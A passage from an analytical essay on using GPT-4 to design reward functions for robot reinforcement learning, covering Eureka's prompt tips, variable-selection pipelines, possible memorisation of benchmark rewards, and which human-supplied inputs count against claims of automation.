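GPT-4 followed this advice closely. It applied the last tip when it divided the Humanoid's speed by 5. It repeated the third tip almost word for word as its reason for changing the CatchUnderarm reward, although its new formula did the opposite.

The tip about exponentials also helps explain why so many of Eureka's rewards look alike. For a distance x, e^(−10x) always lies between 0 and 1. But e^v has no upper limit when v is the robot's speed, so the exponential GPT-4 used in the Humanoid search did not bound the reward. GPT-4 then needed the tip about large components to correct the result. The penalties it wrote backwards also use a decaying exponential, which suits a reward for being close but not a penalty for being fast.

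It is unclear how much the tips improved the final rewards. The test that removed the component values from GPT-4's feedback doesn't isolate the tips' effect. In the MiniGrid study, similar advice in the form of a fixed list of mistakes accounted for most of the gain from refinement on KeyCorridor. Eureka's tips plausibly matter too, though GPT-4 may have needed them less than the small model in that study.

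### Choosing variables from a long list

Cartpole has only four observed variables, so almost any reward will use the right ones, but the two-handed tasks have between 398 and 446. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of variables as a separate search problem.

The pipeline keeps a table with a row for every state variable, recording how many earlier rewards used the variable and how much it seems to have contributed to success. To estimate the contribution, a program divides each reward's success rate equally among the variables it used. For example, if one reward uses variables A, B and C and reaches 60% success, each variable is credited with 20 percentage points. If another uses A and D and reaches 80%, each is credited with 40.

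| Variable | Times used | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 1 | 0.4 |

The prompt gives GPT-4 this table and encourages it to try variables with a high contribution and few uses, such as D. The estimate is crude because D gets as much credit as A even if only A helped. But unlike Eureka's prompt, the table covers the whole search, and it stays the same length.

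The pipeline also separates the choice of a reward's variables from the choice of its formula, which Eureka makes together. In odd-numbered rounds, GPT-4 looks for different variables. In even-numbered rounds, if the best reward's success rate reaches a threshold, GPT-4 keeps that reward's variables and changes its formula. Otherwise, it continues looking for variables.

With the same number of candidates as a single Eureka search, this method did better than Eureka on nine of the 20 two-handed tasks, equally well on five and worse on six. This is weak evidence of an overall advantage, because a split at least as uneven as nine to six would occur about 61% of the time if neither method were better. Tests on four tasks give some evidence that the table itself helps; on DoorCloseOutward, for example, adding it raised the success rate from 0.37 to 0.59.

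People also have to choose the threshold well. Heng and colleagues set it to the average success rate of 16 initial rewards and concluded that this was too high on the six tasks where Eureka did better. When they tried a fixed threshold of 0.1 on two of these tasks, CatchAbreast reached 0.54 and DoorCloseOutward 1.00, slightly above Eureka's 0.50 and 0.96. They made this change after seeing the first results, so it needs a test on other tasks.

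In this pipeline, the language model chooses the variables, but only from a list written by the environment's programmers. If the list leaves out the force on a fingertip, no reward can use it. Choosing from the list is still a real part of reward design. In ProgressCounts, one irrelevant speed variable apparently reduced success on a throwing task to zero.

Here too, an expert supplies the code for the success condition. A second instance of GPT-4 uses that code to rewrite the user's task description so that it lists the objects, their starting conditions and their goal states. The rewrite could prevent contradictions like the one between the two door tasks. It also passes information from the success condition to the model that writes the reward, although that model never sees the code. On their own, the rewritten descriptions improved results only marginally.

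If a task has no success condition, GPT-4 can write one based on the condition for another task in the same environment, but an expert has to write that first condition. Heng and colleagues call the generated conditions expert-level but publish no comparison with conditions that experts wrote for the same tasks.

### What the language model may remember

A language model also uses knowledge from its training data. If that data included a benchmark's hand-designed reward, the model could reuse parts of the expert's design in the reward it generates, even if the prompt left them out.

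Ma and colleagues argue that their results are unlikely to come from GPT-4 having seen the benchmarks' code in training, because its training data ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks appeared around then or later. But in an appendix they grant that researchers had long used many of the Isaac Gym tasks, even if GPT-4 had never seen this version of the code. The dates therefore make it less likely that GPT-4 copied a particular file, but it could still have read many other rewards for balancing a pole or making a humanoid run.

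The correlation between generated and hand-designed rewards was higher on simpler and more common tasks, as we would expect if GPT-4 had memorized rewards for familiar tasks. But simple tasks also have fewer sensible rewards, so two designers working independently might choose similar ones.

In the Humanoid search with human comments, GPT-4's first reward function takes inputs called `death_cost`, `energy_cost_scale` and `joints_at_limit_cost_scale`, none of which appear in the observation code that Ma and colleagues published for this task. The code could only run if the environment had these variables, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have invented them. Either the prompt in this experiment contained more of the environment's code, or GPT-4 reproduced the names from its training data. In both cases, it had a list of penalties that people had already chosen to include. This was a side experiment,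 so it doesn't show that the same thing happened in the main tests.

Renaming the variables would be one way to look for such memories. There appears to be no published test that does this for generated reward code and then trains agents on the results. Related work suggests what might happen:

- *Predicting an environment:* *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tests methods in which a language model writes a program that predicts how an environment behaves. With less informative names, agents using the paper's own method, Pinductor, earned less reward across environments. Its outputs still mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 runs, so renaming doesn't necessarily hide a well-known benchmark. A second method suffered less and sometimes improved. The paper warns that some of this may be noise and that mentioning MiniGrid doesn't prove reliance on it.
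- *Understanding code:* *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) finds that misleading names can steer a model's answers, and that none of the remedies it tested removes the problem. The effect is smaller and less consistent when the surrounding code determines the answer without the name.
- *Writing code:* *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025) reports that models can solve some programming tasks whose text is garbled beyond recognition. Performance fell much more sharply on datasets the models had not seen, which the paper takes as confirmation that they had met the others in training.

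Rewards learned from a language model's preferences also seem to depend on the model's prior knowledge. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), language models compare behaviours and a reward model learns from their choices. This worked in a wide range of domains, but where the language model's prior knowledge was insufficient, the researchers used further training on data from the task.

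Experiments with new tasks don't settle the question either. Eureka's pen spinning relied on a reward for a familiar problem, and the Gran Turismo agents that raced in reverse or drifted had no hand-designed reward for comparison.

An adequate test would have to separate memory from the useful information in a name. A model that doesn't know which variable is the height of the torso will write a bad reward whether or not it remembers the benchmark. The test could use four versions of the same task:

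| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Original names | Normal performance |
| Neutral names, each with an accurate definition | Whether familiar names help beyond their meaning |
| Neutral names without definitions | How much the meaning of the variables contributes |
| Original names, but a changed goal or changed physics | Whether the model adapts or repeats a familiar reward |

In the last version, the familiar reward should fail. For example, a humanoid might have to run under a low ceiling, where a bonus for an upright torso would make it hit its head. Specialists would write a new reward for each changed task to show how much harder the task had become. If success fell from 80% to 50% with generated rewards and from 70% to 65% with the new human-written ones, added difficulty would not explain 25 of the 30 percentage points lost with generated rewards.

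The test would also need many independently generated rewards. If they vary as much as Wang and colleagues found on DoorKey-8×8, it would need about 90 per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. This is feasible in a grid world. With the two-handed robots, four versions would take 360 training runs of 100 million interactions each. The total of 36 billion interactions is somewhat less than the 40 billion in five Eureka searches on one task.

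### Whether these inputs count against automation

Cardenoso and Caarls argue that Eureka automates the refinement of a reward but not the definition of good performance. On this view, people still do much of the difficult work, but they do it earlier. They decide when a drawer counts as open, which points on a kettle to name and what advice to give the language model. Designers of a new task may find these decisions as hard as writing a reward. They may also lack the source code or have to train the robot in the real world.

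The opposing argument is that hand design needs most of the same inputs. A person can't write a reward for opening a drawer without a variable for the drawer's position, and can't train an agent without choosing settings for PPO. The benchmarks supplied these inputs for both generated and hand-designed rewards, so the inputs don't explain why generated rewards often did better. Ma and colleagues say that the source code only has to expose the environment's variables, which is easy to arrange. Sarukkai and colleagues add that many real-robot projects train in simulators whose code is available anyway.

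Each argument is right about some of the inputs. Which one applies to an input depends on whether a person designing the reward by hand would also need it, and on how often someone has to prepare it.

| Input | Needed for hand design? | How often somebody prepares it |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | Yes | Once per environment |
| Training settings | Yes | Once per environment or task |
| Success metric as code | Not always, because a designer can watch the agent | Once per task |
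| Prompt advice | No | Once per pipeline |
| Helper functions | Useful but not required | Once per group of tasks |
| Stage indicators | Not as separate code, but the designer has to know the stages | Once per task or task family |
| Comments on trained agents | The designer watches the agents anyway | Every round |

State variables and training settings are therefore poor evidence against automation. Prompt advice is extra work, but the work per task is small when the same few lines serve 29 tasks. The success metric is the strongest example of work that automation can add. A designer who trains 10 agents can judge them by eye, while a program that trains 80 needs a metric in code or another automatic judge. This adds no work where a benchmark already has a metric, but for goals such as driving politely or running with a natural gait, writing one may be the hardest part.

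Which inputs count against a pipeline also depends on the claim. If the claim is that the pipeline saves work, only the inputs that a human designer would not also receive count. DrS saved work on cabinet doors, where the stage indicators took far less code than the hand-designed reward, though the results were somewhat worse. If the claim is that a language model can work out how to reward a task from a sentence, every input that carries knowledge of the task counts, including those that a human designer would also receive. Eureka's results support this claim less well than the first, because the model received a metric, a list of relevant quantities and advice on combining them along with the sentence.

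However, lines of code are only a rough measure of work. A better measure would be the hours two groups of engineers spend before an agent succeeds at the same new task, with one group writing a reward by hand and the other preparing a pipeline's inputs.
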